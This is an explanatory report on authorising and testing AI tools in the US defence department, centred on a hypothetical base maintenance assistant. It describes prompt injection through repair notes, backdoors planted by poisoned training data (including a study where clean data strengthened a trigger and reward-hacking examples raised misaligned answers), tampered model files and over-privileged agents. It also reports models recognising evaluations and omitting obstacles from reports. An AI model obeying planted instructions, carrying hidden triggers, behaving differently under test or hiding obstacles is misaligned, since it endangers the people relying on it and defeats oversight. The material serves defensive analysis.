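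Suppliers update their models often, and many updates are improvements. Sending each one back to the official would restore the delays that continuous authorisation was meant to remove, so it would be better to add a control gate for the model. The base would keep a fixed set of past cases, including the identical pumps, and would give a new model live work only after it had done well enough on them. This works only if the supplier announces the change and keeps the old model running in the meantime, which the contract would need to require.

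Department policy already contains the requirements needed to handle such a change. Under the 2024 criteria, teams are to evaluate how changes to a system or its environment affect its cyber defences. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the September instruction requires organisations to verify that an AI tool meets its performance benchmarks before they deploy it, and to keep monitoring those benchmarks while it operates. If the base made one of those benchmarks a control gate, the pipeline would detect the swap. With the benchmark only in a quarterly report, the new model could draft work orders for weeks before anyone checked its performance.

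### Letting AI do the assessing

Carroll's most ambitious proposals would have AI models do much of the assessment. Once a system had its critical controls in place, AI red teams (agents that attack a system as an enemy would) would test it continuously, and the programme would stop working through the remaining controls as a checklist. The agents could test hundreds of systems without notice, and the few human experts could spend their time on the hardest ones.

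Carroll would then let most systems with a valid ATO spread across the services without further approval, relying on the red teams to find problems afterwards. Under Project Gatekeeper, the Army has a more modest plan to use frontier models to strengthen its existing security tools, combine those tools' reports and help decide which flaws to fix first.

The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Carroll acknowledges the danger and replies that assessors already rely on checklists for technology they don't understand. That is a fair criticism of the present system, but relying on one model carries a further risk. Different assessors tend to miss different flaws, while a single model assessing 300 systems could miss the same flaw in all of them, and an attacker who found it could exploit it repeatedly.

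The danger also depends on what the red team reports. If an agent reports that it broke into the maintenance application, an engineer can check the claim by repeating the steps. A report that it found nothing is harder to check, because the system may be secure or the agent may not have been good enough, and a busy official has an incentive to assume the system is secure. AI red teams are therefore most trustworthy when they report flaws. Using a clean report to waive the remaining controls, as Carroll's plan would in effect do, requires evidence of how many known flaws the agents miss. Carroll offers no such figures, but the department could get them by planting flaws in test systems and counting how many the agents find.

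The agents can also do harm while testing. An agent that gets into the base's live maintenance application might shut down a real pump, so the base would want to run the agent on a copy of the application first.

People will still have to judge the agents' work. Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*, reported in November that the department was making AI central to its cybersecurity training. But staff who know how to use an AI tool may not be able to tell when its security report is wrong, and Carroll accepts that some will still need deep technical knowledge.

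Carroll also proposes an AI reciprocity agent that would search the government's separate stores of security assessments and pass relevant findings to each system's red team. If somebody found a flaw in a cloud service that the assistant uses, the base would hear of it immediately instead of at the next review. But the agent would need access to records of unrepaired weaknesses across the government. Today the barriers between those stores slow reciprocity, but they also limit the damage from an intruder, who has to break into each store separately. An intruder who took over the agent could collect records of many systems' weaknesses at once.

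Carroll calls this the most pressing risk. The proposed safeguards include hiding the names of systems and units, having people check what leaves the store, and starting with unclassified systems whose loss would do little harm. They would also permanently exclude nuclear command systems. Hiding names may conceal less than it seems to, because a report on fire pumps, hangar doors and chillers obviously describes an air base.

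A narrower tool would avoid much of the danger. To protect the assistant, the base needs to know about new flaws in the services the assistant shares with other programmes, but not about the private weaknesses of an Army payroll system. The department could alert each programme to flaws in the services on its own component list, without giving any agent access to everything else.

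## Security risks particular to AI models

An alert about a flawed component is useful when somebody can find the flaw in the code and patch it. The base's assistant also relies on two models, a fault predictor and a rented language model, and most of their weaknesses are in the numbers adjusted by training, often billions of them, rather than in code. A scanner can't point to a faulty line, and engineers usually can't remove one bad behaviour without retraining the model or putting a filter around it.

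Ordinary controls also depend on software keeping commands separate from data. When a technician types a repair note, the maintenance application stores it without running it as a command. A language model, however, receives its instructions and the repair note as a single text, and nothing reliably marks which words it should follow. The login system can identify who wrote the note but can't establish how the model will respond to it.

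### Hidden instructions

Prompt injection means placing instructions for a model in material that it reads as part of its work. On the base, that material could be a repair note, a manufacturer's bulletin or a message from a parts supplier. An attacker without a network account may only need a way to get such a document into the records. The assistant might then draft an order to shut down a healthy sprinkler pump, or leave a dangerous fault out of the morning's list, even though every login was legitimate and the sensor readings were genuine.

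The usual defence is a guardrail, such as a filter that checks a model's inputs and outputs. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) applies ideas related to Gödel's incompleteness theorems to such defences. According to CADE's news summary, *NIST study questions limits of fixed AI safety guardrails*, the paper shows that no finite set of rules can stop every adversarial prompt. NIST, where Vassilev works, treats the proof as a reason to keep monitoring and updating defences after installing them.

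The proof concerns whether a perfect set of rules can exist, so it does not show how often any filter the base could buy would succeed. Even if a filter stops 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A real attacker would probably do better by learning from each failure.

The base's better protection is the rule that the assistant only drafts orders and a planner reads them, because this can work even if nobody recognises the attack. The planner still has to notice a bad order that looks reasonable, so the screen should show the readings and notes behind each draft.

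### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can add or alter training examples may be able to teach a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. If the contractor trains the fault predictor on ten years of the base's sensor records, somebody with access to those records might teach it to report failing pumps in one hangar as healthy. The obvious safeguard is to screen the data before training, but a recent study shows how screening can fail.

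Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding harmless data to poisoned training data can strengthen the poison's effect. They told a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German in them, for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model trained on only these lists never answered in German. The researchers then mixed in 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

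Longer training doesn't explain the change, because the same 5,000 lists still had no effect when the researchers trained on them for as many steps as they used for the mixture. They suggest that training on the poisoned lists alone tends to link German to the task of continuing a sequence, because the task always appears with the name Michael in those lists. The clean lists show the same task without German, so adding them leads training to link German to the name.

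Harmful behaviour followed the same pattern, though less strongly. Clarke and colleagues trained the model on examples of cheating a grading test, each paired with an instruction that asked only for a pass. After training on those examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers (harmful ones its developers wouldn't want) 6.7% of the time under that instruction, about as often as before training. When the examples made up only a fifth of the training set, the rate rose to 15.7%. The rate under an ordinary instruction didn't change.

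The most relevant test for the fault predictor used a small program that classifies handwritten digits. The researchers put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The trained classifier misread other digits with a patch as 7 in 9.8% of cases. This rose to 60.5% after the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images without patches to the training data, and the classifier still almost never misread a digit without a patch. An engineer who tested a similarly poisoned fault predictor on ordinary readings would see nothing wrong.

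These findings are a problem for any method that judges training examples one at a time. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) includes a prompt for screening examples by whether training a model on many like them would contribute to misalignment. A perfect screener applying the same kind of test to the German lists would nearly always let them through, because the danger came from mixing them with clean data. Training on even 100,000 of the lists without clean data produced German at most 4% of the time.

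The experiments used small models, and the backdoor didn't form when there were too few poisoned examples or when the clean data was unrelated to them. But clean data had the strongest effect when it closely matched the poisoned examples in task and format, as the base's routine records would. The contractor should therefore test a model trained on the complete mixture, and the base should control who can edit the records.

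### Leaks of sensitive data

The language model's supplier might keep the data the base sends, so the impact level and the contract have to cover that risk. A model trained on the base's records may also repeat parts of them to people who shouldn't see them.

An assistant can also leak information without being attacked. Suppose it can read every maintenance record, and a visiting contractor with permission to see only one building's records asks which hangars have broken fire protection. If the assistant answers, the contractor learns something the maintenance application would not have shown. The full list is also more sensitive than any single repair record, because it would help someone plan an attack.

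The application should check the user's permissions before it fetches a record, so that the model never receives anything the user isn't allowed to see. Telling the model to keep the record secret is a much weaker protection, because a clever question or a hidden instruction may get around it. For the same reason, the contractor shouldn't train a shared model on records that only some of its users are allowed to read.

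### Tampered model files

The base has to trust the supplier to protect the rented language model, because the base never holds the model's file. The fault predictor, however, is a file on the maintenance server. Some model file formats can carry code that runs when a computer loads the file, so a tampered predictor could give an intruder control of the server. An intruder could also change some of the numbers in the file so that the predictor runs normally but misses certain faults.

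A conventional control works well against both. The contractor calculates a cryptographic hash, a short code derived from the whole file, and signs it. The server recalculates the hash before loading the predictor and blocks the file if the hashes don't match. The base can also require a file format that stores only numbers. A matching hash doesn't show that the contractor's original was sound, so the base needs to check the records of the model's origin for that.

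### Agents with too much access

An agent acts through its accounts and connections to other systems, so its permissions limit the harm it can do. The base's assistant can only save drafts. The squadron might grow tired of approving routine orders and let the assistant send email, order parts and operate the building controls. A hidden instruction that would previously have led to a bad draft could then cause the assistant to turn off a pump.

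The department is already using agents. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, gives a total of 378 AI use cases reported across the department as of February. The use cases the auditors examined included agentic AI. A use case is a task rather than a program, so the total is little help in judging what the 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil can access.

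The safeguard is least privilege, an old practice of giving each account only the access its task requires. The assistant would have its own account, so that the logs separate its actions from the planner's. It could read sensor data and repair records, and write only to the drafts folder. This takes more work than giving the assistant the planner's login, because someone has to list what the task needs and update the list when the task changes.

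### The department's tailoring guide

The *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) adapts the Risk Management Framework to systems that contain AI models. The first version appeared in July 2024, and the second, a year later, added controls for assessing the models themselves.

The guide divides an AI system into the model and the infrastructure layer, meaning the computers and services that host the model. The infrastructure needs an authorisation to operate (ATO). The model goes through a process called Assess Only, and the team adds the results to the infrastructure's authorisation package. Adding a model to an approved system doesn't usually require a new authorisation, but the authorising official decides, and a change in risk should trigger one. Officials aren't responsible for a model's performance, but they should consider performance figures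 when making decisions. An official therefore has grounds to reconsider the authorisation if a replacement language model makes more mistakes than the previous one.

The life cycle starts with design and acquisition, when the main worry is a compromised supplier or dataset. Threats during development include poisoning and unauthorised access to training data. The guide then covers deployment and use, monitoring, and disposal, when the team must destroy the model's weights and test results and wipe the servers.

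For deployed systems, the guide separates five use cases, which differ mainly in how the infrastructure gets its approval:

- *Hardware*, such as a server on the base, goes through the ordinary framework.
- *Cloud computing* follows the department's cloud security requirements.
- *Hybrid cloud* leaves the authorising official to assemble the package, and a public cloud service needs an extra authorisation.
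- *Weapons systems* go through the ordinary framework and must also follow the department's directive on autonomous weapons.
- *Edge computing*, on small devices near the sensors, puts the model's evidence in the device's own package if it has one, and otherwise in the package that covers the device.

The base's assistant falls under two of these, because its fault predictor runs on a local server and its language model runs in a cloud.

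The guide mostly adapts existing controls by marking whether each suits the infrastructure, the model or both. For example, the provenance control for acquiring a system applies only to the model, while least privilege applies to both. This gives security staff a familiar place to start, but some controls don't transfer easily. Input validation works on a date field because the software can reject anything that isn't a date. But a repair note can contain any English sentence, and the guide doesn't explain which to reject.

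DoD's guide lists 23 threats to deployed systems and addresses them all in one paragraph of general protections, such as access control, encryption and monitoring. The list includes "injection attacks", but the guide doesn't mention prompt injection or AI agents. It suggests penetration testing and file integrity checks during development but not during deployment, even though an intruder could tamper with the predictor after the base installs it. Teams can add both checks to deployment, since the suggested controls are only a starting point.

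Monitoring should detect departures from a model's trained behaviour, floods of junk data meant to influence its output, and queries designed to make monitoring expensive. Teams should also scan for vulnerabilities whenever they add a model. The guide leaves the CDAO and system owners to decide how far performance may fall before someone must act, and if they set no threshold, the base could let the assistant get worse for months and still comply.

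The document is guidance, but it repeats some binding policy. The framework's usual requirements for a valid authorisation, monitoring and yearly reviews apply, and the authorisation package must also include the model's assessment. An official who accepts the risk of not monitoring must document the reasons. A system that exchanges data with another outside its boundary needs a written agreement on how the two interact. Teams have more freedom in choosing controls from the lists, setting the conditions for retraining and deciding whether a model's outputs have become sensitive enough to need a higher category. They don't have to apply the guide retroactively to systems already in operation, but should use it in upgrades and annual reviews.

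### What Congress required

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the secretary of defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must cover threats including prompt injection, data leakage, model tampering and attacks through the files that store models. It must also set training requirements for staff and standards for testing, auditing and monitoring.

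The same section required a review of the department's existing practices and a report to Congress by 31 August. The report had to assess the risks of authorised and unauthorised AI software, identify gaps and consider commercial tools that protect models while they run. Three weeks before the deadline, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described the report as still due. It is unclear whether the department met either deadline.

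U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the secretary to write a security framework for contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. The framework must cover insider threats, poisoned data, tampering and theft, and the secretary must then change the procurement rules so that contractors have to follow it. Requirements should match the risk, and the strictest should give protection similar to that of national security systems. The secretary must also weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development. The section sets a 180-day deadline for a progress report to Congress but no deadline for the framework.

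The framework is to extend existing schemes as far as possible, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how contractors protect sensitive information. But Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*, reported in July that the department had dropped its plan to require certification by outside assessors and would keep self-assessment. By late October, a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). If the AI framework extended CMMC in its present form, many contractors would assess their own AI security.

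Congress is considering two further measures, neither of which is law. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a proposal for new reporting requirements on large AI contractors. The House Armed Services Committee has proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which could be particularly useful for hidden instructions because reports of a failed attack on one base could warn the others.

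### What the base can test and what it has to contain

Testing works best when the base can state the right result in advance and check every case that matters. For example, it can check the hash of the predictor's file each time the server loads it. It can list the assistant's permissions and try each forbidden action. To look for leaks, it can plant a fake record, log in as a user who isn't allowed to see it, and check whether the application passes the record to the model.

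Testing cannot rule out attacks through hidden instructions, because the attacker chooses the wording after the test and testers cannot try every possible sentence. Attack tests are still worth running, but a clean result is weak evidence of security, as it is with AI red teams. The base should therefore assume that some hidden instruction will eventually work and limit what the assistant can do when that happens.

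Limiting access makes the assistant less useful. The base could loosen the limits where staff can easily undo a mistake. Ordering the wrong air filter wastes a little money, so the assistant might order filters without approval, but a person should still approve anything that turns off fire protection.

Backdoors are also hard to find by testing because the testers don't know the trigger. Limiting access helps less with a poisoned fault predictor, which can report a failing pump as healthy without using a forbidden permission or producing a draft for the planner to reject. The base needs a way to notice the failure that doesn't depend on the model, such as an alarm that goes off when vibration passes a fixed limit. It should also continue routine pump inspections when the predictor finds nothing wrong.

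## Showing that an AI tool works well enough

Alarms and routine inspections limit the damage when the assistant fails, but the squadron also needs to know how often it will fail. Reliability is a probability, so a supplier's claim that the tool is "reliable" is meaningful only if it specifies the task, the operating conditions, what counts as a failure, the tolerable failure rate and the level of confidence.

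The assistant's task could be to turn a flag from the fault predictor into a draft work order. Its operating conditions, which official texts often call the "operational design domain", could be the base's 300 buildings, their current sensors, and repair notes in the technicians' shorthand. A draft fails if it names the wrong equipment, orders an unnecessary shutdown or leaves out a safety step. Clumsy wording doesn't count as a failure.

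The tolerable failure rate depends on the consequences of a failure. The squadron could accept one bad air-filter order in 20, but not one wrong sprinkler pump in 20, so it should count dangerous failures separately and set a stricter limit for them.

### How many trials it takes

Suppose a tester runs the assistant on n cases and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p, it has a 1 − p chance of getting one case right and a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting n independent cases right. The tester wants a bad tool to have little chance of passing. For a confidence level C, that chance may be at most 1 − C:

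(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the number of clean trials required:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the tester needs 299 trials without a failure, because ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) is 298.07. The required number of trials rises quickly as the tolerable failure rate falls. The last column of the table assumes that the assistant produces 400 drafts a day.

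| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed at 95% confidence | Failures at that rate, with 400 drafts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 20 a day |
| 1% | 299 | 4 a day |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | one every two and a half days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | one every 25 days |

Even with a failure rate of 0.1%, the base would have only a 67% chance of getting through a day of 400 drafts without a bad one (0.999⁴⁰⁰). At 1%, the chance would be under 2%.

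The 95% confidence level means a tool that fails at least 1% of the time has at most a 5% chance of passing the 299-trial test. It doesn't mean a tool that passes has a 95% chance of being good, because that chance also depends on how likely the tool was to be good before the test.

Good tools can also fail the test. A tool with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. The tester can decide beforehand to allow one failure, but then needs 473 trials to support the same claim. Repeating the test until the tool passes is not a fair alternative. A tool that fails 1% of the time has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts at the test, so an unimproved tool will probably pass eventually if the supplier keeps resubmitting it.

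Grading the trials takes far more work than running them. If two people each spend five minutes on every draft, 299 drafts take about 50 hours of work and 2,995 take about 500. The base can manage the 299-draft test for each new model, but the larger test would occupy three people full time for a month.

### When the calculation misleads

The formula assumes that the test cases are a random sample of future work. Suppose that 2% of real flags concern equipment with an identical twin nearby, like the two sprinkler pumps, and that the assistant picks the wrong twin half the time. Its true failure rate is then at least 1%, or four bad drafts a day. If the test cases include no twins, the assistant could pass 30,000 trials without revealing this fault.

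The cases also have to be independent. A tester might reword each of 30 old repair records ten times to make 300 cases. If the rewording makes no difference to the assistant, those are really 30 trials, and 30 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 10%. Similarly, the assistant could produce 299 drafts in one day, but they would all come from the same weather and perhaps the same broken chiller. A sample spread over a year of records would be much better.

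Even with a good sample, test results go out of date when the base installs new boilers, a new contractor writes notes in unfamiliar abbreviations, or the supplier changes the model.

Finally, people may disagree about the right answer. One experienced planner would shut the pump down at once, while another would wait until the hangar was empty. If the graders disagree on 5% of drafts, the tester can't tell whether the failure rate is 1% or 3%. A written definition of failure helps, as does having both graders work independently and a third person settle the differences. Where either answer is acceptable, the tester should accept both, because otherwise the test measures whether the assistant agrees with one planner.

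### Developmental and operational testing

The department divides testing into two main kinds. Developmental testing, done while engineers are building the system, checks whether its parts meet their specifications. Operational testing checks whether ordinary users can do their work with the system under realistic conditions. An assistant could draft orders perfectly from tidy records in the contractor's office but be useless on the base because planners can't see which sensor reading prompted each order.

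Developmental testing can't cover every situation a trained model might encounter. The Department of War's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* says that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components, and that the methods and tools are still emerging. The guidebook for this work, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), calls for developers to test how people and the system work together before the design is fixed, because changes are expensive later. It also tells them to examine calibrated trust, which means that users trust a tool about as much as its performance deserves.

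The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) is the main document on operational testing of AI. It covers systems bought through the department's acquisition process and concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. The base's fault predictor uses supervised learning if the contractor trained it on records marked "failed" and "healthy".

The manual separates data by use. Developers train the model on one set and tune it on another. They share a third set with the testers, so that both sides measure the finished model in the same way. The testers keep an independent set to themselves, which shares no cases with the others. This set has to represent real operations, include unfamiliar cases and allow for erroneous inputs. For the predictor, the base could hold back all the records from 30 buildings, plus some readings from a sensor that had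 come loose. If the contractor saw those records, it could tune the predictor to them, even unintentionally, and the test would then reveal little about how the predictor performs on the other buildings.

Testers must also choose suitable measures. The manual names accuracy, precision and recall, and the fault predictor shows why accuracy is not enough. Suppose ten of 1,000 pump readings come from failing pumps, and the predictor flags 20 readings, eight of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 40%. Its recall, the share of real faults it finds, is 80%. It has raised 12 false alarms and missed two faults, so its accuracy is 98.6%. A predictor that never flagged anything would miss every failing pump but have a higher accuracy, 99%.

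The manual also requires testing the people and the tool as one system. Testers have to examine how often it performs its task correctly, how quickly it responds and how much work it can handle. They also look at whether users can predict what it will do and whether they notice unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. On the base, that would mean giving planners a normal morning's queue, with the phone ringing and some drafts the tester knows are wrong. The result would apply to the people and the tool together, so changing the screen or the staffing could alter it even if the model stayed the same.

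Other requirements apply after the tool enters service. The programme manager must set out in advance what will trigger more testing. The testers must support monitoring that can detect when incoming data has drifted from the test data, as well as ways to return to an earlier version if performance becomes a problem.

The manual explicitly excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, though the department promises to update it when test procedures for them mature. Testers therefore have a detailed manual for the predictor but none for the language model that drafts the orders, which is harder to test. The current procedures would also be hard to apply to the language model, because testers are supposed to use the contract to seek access to a model's training data and trained parameters, and a company renting out a commercial model is unlikely to hand over either.

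The base can still test the complete assistant as software. The Department of Defense's *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (5000.96, 2024) covers software-intensive systems, with no exception for AI. "Live fire" testing examines whether a system survives attack, including cyberattack. Before coding starts, the programme manager and testers agree what "done" means and rank the tests by risk to the mission. Developers then test each piece of code and rerun old tests to check that changes haven't broken anything. Further tests cover the whole system's functions and the connections between its parts. These tests are good at catching faults like the Fahrenheit error in the joining code, because the right answer is known exactly.

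Under Manual 5000.96, users also take part throughout development, and testers use help-desk reports and escaped defects (faults that earlier tests missed) in the next round of testing. If planners rejected nine drafts last week for naming the wrong building, those drafts become test cases. These cases help find faults, but testers shouldn't use them to estimate the failure rate, because a set of known failures isn't a random sample.

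### Whether the manuals still bind anyone

Both manuals were still formally in force as of July 2026. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still included them that month and showed no changes to them since December 2024. An instruction issued under the Department of War name also requires testing under 5000.96.

However, the department's AI strategy of January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute, including testing requirements, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. Testing requirements that appear only in a manual could therefore be waived. Under the strategy, the department also aims to put the latest models into use within 30 days of their public release. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, quotes the defence secretary as reasoning that "the risks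 of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

That judgement could be right for a tool that summarises public documents. It is harder to defend for one that drafts orders to turn off fire protection, yet the same deadline applies to both. A base can complete 299 carefully graded trials in thirty days if somebody has prepared the cases beforehand, but not if it only starts planning the tests when the new model comes out. Kane and Chaudhry complain that the department is admitting more models without expanding its capacity to evaluate them. They add that haste can defeat its own purpose, because staff will avoid a tool if nobody has established how it fails.

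Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, writes that each service sets its own standards for evidence, including sample sizes and statistical methods. If the Air Force certifies a tool that predicts faults in aircraft engines, the Navy is not required to look at the test data before trying the tool on ship turbines. Some retesting would be justified, because operating conditions in a ship's engine room are different. But if the Navy ignores the earlier data, it loses useful information about the software and the kinds of mistakes to look for.

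According to Courtney, Congress used section 1533 of the 2026 defence act to order the secretary to set up a team by June 2026 to write a department-wide framework for assessing models, with performance standards and testing procedures. A shared rule on sample size would be a good place to start, if the required size varied with the harm a failure could do.

### The cuts at the test office

The manuals belong to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 to give lawmakers and the defence secretary an independent view of whether weapons work. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to stop work the law didn't require and cut most of its staff.

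Counts of the office's staff before the order differ. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives GAO's figure of 126 civilian posts, of which 106 were filled, while the breakdown by branch in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89. Both give 30 posts after the order, and the breakdown shows a partial recovery to 45 by January 2026. The branch that assesses cybersecurity went from ten posts to five and back to nine. Over the same period, the number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173, partly because of staff shortages and partly because some programmes had merged or ended.

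Hegseth argued that the Pentagon's testing-oversight office duplicated other work and slowed the delivery of weapons, and estimated that cutting it would save about $300 million a year. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025), Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, called the office useful but burdensome and said scaling it back might make some sense because its scope had grown. The armed services still do their own operational testing. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials said the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety.

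One argument against the cuts is that systems need independent testing. William LaPlante, a former head of acquisition, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that programme managers and the builders of a system may not admit that a test was inadequate, and that a service's own testers may lack the influence to get a fault repaired. The office's remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they didn't know. They thought this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. The office also lost ready access to test data for about two months when its support contract stopped.

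GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. But its evidence that oversight has weakened is strong, since it rests on staffing records as well as interviews. The evidence that worse weapons have reached the troops is much weaker, because the staff described a risk rather than an actual case. Still, a lack of known cases wouldn't be very reassuring, because an office that examines fewer systems will document fewer faults even if just as many exist.

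Outsiders also have less information about testing. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the testing office had taken its public reports off its website. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) says that the department had given no analysis to justify the cuts by May 2026, and cites a new law requiring the department to request enough money for the testing office to do its duties. Warren is a critic of the administration, but her complaint about missing analysis is specific, and the department could answer it by publishing the review that Hegseth says preceded the order.

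None of this directly affects the base's assistant, because the office oversees major programmes and would never have put a maintenance tool on its list. The list also omits many larger projects. Scanlon (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that it included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route to service. The base would depend on Air Force testers or do its own testing.

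The indirect effect may be larger. The manual still needs procedures for generative AI, and the office responsible for it now has fewer than half its former civilian posts, by GAO's higher count. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office overseeing responsible use of AI was also short of staff, with three of its ten posts filled by February. Until the procedures exist, each programme has to devise its own test for a language model, and a small programme will be tempted to use someone else's score.

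### Why a public score is not enough

The easiest scores to find come from public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that anybody can use to compare models. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, which measures how often models invent things. In its test of short factual questions, leading models invented answers roughly 27% to 85% of the time. In another test, which asked about things that don't exist, the highest rate was 94%.

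These figures are good evidence that reliability varies enormously between models and tasks, but poor evidence about the assistant. The benchmark dates from April 2025, and the department has since gained much newer models. Answering a factual question is also a different task from drafting an order from a repair record. The assistant might do far better because the record supplies the facts, or it might make mistakes that HalluLens doesn't measure, such as listing the right bearing number for the wrong pump.

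A high score on a public test wouldn't show whether a model is good enough for the base, and neither would a low one. Suppose a new model gets 98% on a public test of office work. The test doesn't include the base's abbreviations, its twin pumps or the contractor's joining code, which might send the model the wrong record. The model may also have seen the questions, or close copies, during training. The 98% is also an average, and the base needs to know what is in the other 2%. A benchmark can reasonably help the contractor choose three models to try out of 20, but choosing between those three and deciding whether any is good enough requires cases from the base.

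OpenAI's reports of November 2026 on its own models describe signs that a model recognised it was being evaluated, and tests in which a model did not mention obstacles it had met. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in one. But if it does, the failure rate in the test won't match the failure rate in use, and running 10,000 more trials won't correct the difference. Using local test cases doesn't automatically solve this problem either.

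The best remedy is to make the test as much like ordinary work as possible. For a few weeks, the assistant could draft orders from live flags while planners wrote their own as usual. Nobody would act on the assistant's drafts, and graders would compare the two sets afterwards. The assistant would receive the same kind of input through the same connection as in service, with little to mark it as a test. Testers would also need to write fewer artificial cases, though they would still have to add some for rare faults, which may not turn up in a few weeks.

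Testers need separate test cases to check whether the assistant reports obstacles. For example, they could remove a pump's repair history before asking for a draft. The grader should pass a draft that says the history is missing, even though it is incomplete, and fail a fluent draft that doesn't mention the gap. The fluent draft is dangerous because the planner has no reason to look for the missing history. Grading only on how well the drafts read would reverse these results.

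### Does the planner make up for a weaker tool?

The assistant arguably needn't be very reliable, because a planner reads every draft. Suppose testing shows that the assistant produces a bad draft less than 1% of the time and that planners miss fewer than one bad draft in ten. If the two are independent, fewer than one draft in 1,000 will be bad and get past the planner.

Showing that directly would take 2,995 clean trials. Because planners check the assistant's drafts, the two parts can be tested separately with 328 trials. These are 299 clean trials of the assistant and 29 bad drafts that planners catch without a miss, since ln(0.05) / ln(0.9) rounds up to 29. The combined confidence is at least 90% instead of 95%, because either test could give a misleading result.

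The weak point is the assumption that the assistant's mistakes and the planners' failures to catch them are independent. Planners are likely to miss the plausible mistakes, and a language model is good at producing plausible text. If the tester plants 29 absurd drafts, planners will catch them all, and the test won't measure how often they miss plausible ones. The planted drafts need to resemble the assistant's real mistakes, which the tester can collect from the trial on live flags.

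The planner's workload also matters. Checking 400 drafts at one minute each takes six hours and 40 minutes, which is most of a working day. A squadron that bought the assistant to save time will probably let planners skim, and the catch rate measured in a careful test will no longer apply.

People also tend to check a tool's work less carefully as the tool improves. Kane and Chaudhry describe this automation bias as well documented in research on people working with machines, and expect articulate, precise recommendations to make it worse. They give no rate at which reviewers miss mistakes, so their evidence supports the direction of the effect but not its size. The size could matter a great deal. Suppose the assistant writes 400 drafts a day. An early version gets 5% of them wrong, and wary planners catch 90% of those 20 bad drafts, so two get through. A later version gets only 1% wrong,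 but planners have come to trust it and catch half of the four bad drafts. Two still get through each day, so the hangars are no safer even though the tool makes a fifth as many mistakes.

Too little trust is also a problem. If the first month goes badly, planners may reject good drafts or go back to writing every order themselves, and the base will have paid for a tool nobody uses. The guidebook's idea of calibrated trust is therefore more useful than telling planners to be careful. Planners can match their trust to the tool's reliability only if somebody tells them where it fails, for example that it is nearly always right about filters but confuses equipment with similar numbers.

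So human review can justify a lower standard for the model, but only to the extent that the base has measured how well the planners catch mistakes. The base should keep planting a few bad drafts after the assistant goes live, with a block that stops them from reaching a technician, and track how many the planners catch. If the catch rate falls from 90% to 60%, four times as many mistakes get through, even if the model hasn't changed.

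For most orders, a modest standard and a quick look by the planner would be enough. Orders that turn off fire protection should have a second check that doesn't depend on the planner's attention. The technician could scan the label on the pump before closing the valve, and the maintenance application could block the job if the number on the label didn't match the sensor that raised the alarm. That check needs no AI, and the base can test it completely.

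## Assurance cases and the British approach

The label check is the base's third safeguard against turning off the wrong sprinklers, after the tests of the model and the planner who reads each draft. Somebody still has to show that the three together are enough. An assurance case does this with a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it.

The *claim* is a statement precise enough to turn out false. The *evidence* consists of test results, records and analyses, and the *argument* explains why that evidence supports the claim. The *stated doubts*, which specialists call defeaters, are reasons why the claim could be false even if all the evidence is accurate.

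### A case for the sprinkler pumps

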